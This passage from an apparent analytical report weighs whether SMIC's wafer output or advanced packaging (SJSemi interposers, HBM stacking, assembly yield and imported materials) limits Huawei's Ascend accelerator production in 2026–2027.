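JP Morgan also estimated that SMIC takes about six months to process a wafer, followed by two months for packaging and module assembly. 3DTested compares this with 90 to 100 days for a 7-nanometre-class wafer at TSMC and 30 to 60 days for CoWoS packaging. By these figures, SMIC takes about twice as long as TSMC to process a wafer, but packaging in China takes about as long as the upper end of TSMC's range. A backlog of dies at the packaging lines would probably have made that stage longer. The eight-month total also means that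 wafers SMIC started after about April 2026 were too late for that year's accelerators.

Huawei's reported plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 is closer to JP Morgan's view than to SemiAnalysis'. It is also hard to reconcile with 1.5 million accelerators, which would need about 3 million dies because the 910C and the 950 each use two compute dies. Either Huawei raised its plan, or some reports confused dies with finished accelerators. If reports confused the two, output in 2026 could be around half of Epoch AI's estimate, and logic would be the likely cause.

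The evidence that packaging is the bottleneck is much weaker. *DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950*, a post on the developer site dev.to, calls packaging the tightest short-term bottleneck. According to the post, JCET has an HBM plant in Dongguan running at full capacity, Tongfu's lines are fully loaded and Quliang is speeding up its expansion. But its list of suppliers leaves out SJSemi, which had about 85% of mainland China's 2.5D revenue in 2024. The post also calls SMIC's capacity the binding constraint through at least 2028.

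SJSemi's flat sales count against the post's claim, as does the uncertainty about whether JCET and Tongfu package Ascends at all. An HBM plant running at capacity would mainly be evidence that memory stacking is limited. Stacking is packaging work, but a lack of stacking capacity limits the number of memory stacks rather than the number of accelerators a 2.5D line can assemble.

### What could make packaging the limit?

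Packaging would become the limit soonest if Huawei got much more HBM, for example because the US relaxed its controls or CXMT's yields improved sharply. In the high case for 2026, unlimited memory would raise output from 1.5 million accelerators to 2.2 million, the most that packaging would allow. The forecast by Patel and colleagues of more than 5 million 910Cs doesn't account for this limit. If each 910C uses two small interposers, 5 million would need about 18,000 interposer wafers a month before any losses. SJSemi's 16,000-wafer project couldn't supply that many even if all of it went to Ascend.

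**Larger packages** would take up more capacity even if the number of accelerators stayed the same. A wafer holds about 27 interposers for a 950DT but only 14 for a 960DT with four compute dies. In the low case for 2027, the lines can process about 57,000 interposer wafers a year. If 750,000 950PRs took 35,000 of them, the rest would be enough for only about 250,000 960DTs. CXMT could supply memory for 350,000 if a quarter of its twelve-die stacks worked, so packaging would be the limit. If the 950PR needs no silicon interposer, though, the lines could package more than 600,000 960DTs, and memory would still be the limit.

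The pressure for larger packages will probably grow. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese production increases. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. It concludes that the weakness of Huawei's individual chips will then start to matter more than HBM supply. Until Huawei can stack logic dies, its main remedy is to put more silicon in each package, which makes it more dependent on companies such as SJSemi.

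Bridge interposers would make this possible, but SJSemi isn't yet producing them in volume. A 300-millimetre wafer holds only four square six-reticle interposers by the usual formula, or seven with a careful layout. With 54% of the 16,000-wafer project and an 80% yield, SJSemi could make about 330,000 to 580,000 such packages a year. If Huawei designed a chip for this process before it was ready, packaging could delay the whole product, even if Huawei had enough dies and memory.

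Hybrid-bonded memory, such as Huawei's planned five-layer HBM, would shift some of the difficulty from DRAM to packaging. Joining five wafers takes four rounds of bonding, so Huawei could then run short of wafer-bonding capacity instead of suitable DRAM. SJSemi plans to build 3D stacking capacity of 4,000 wafers a month in Jiangyin, in addition to its new Shanghai plant, but Huawei may choose another company.

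**Low assembly yield** could greatly reduce Huawei's accelerator output even if memory remained the scarcest input. The estimate of 350,000 960DTs in 2027 assumes that 80% of packages survive assembly. If each package instead required 14 placements that each succeeded 95% of the time, only 49% would survive, and the same memory would be enough for about 214,000 accelerators. Extra bonding machines wouldn't help, because each attempt uses up another eight stacks of HBM. Better process control would recover many of the lost accelerators without more HBM.

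Losing access to foreign tools or materials could have the most sudden effect. If Japan stopped supplying thinning machines, existing lines could keep running until they ran out of spare parts, and the loss would mainly hinder expansion. If it stopped supplying moulding resin or substrate film, which don't keep for long, the lines could run short within months. Packaging would then limit output, almost regardless of how many dies and memory stacks Huawei had, until its suppliers qualified replacements.
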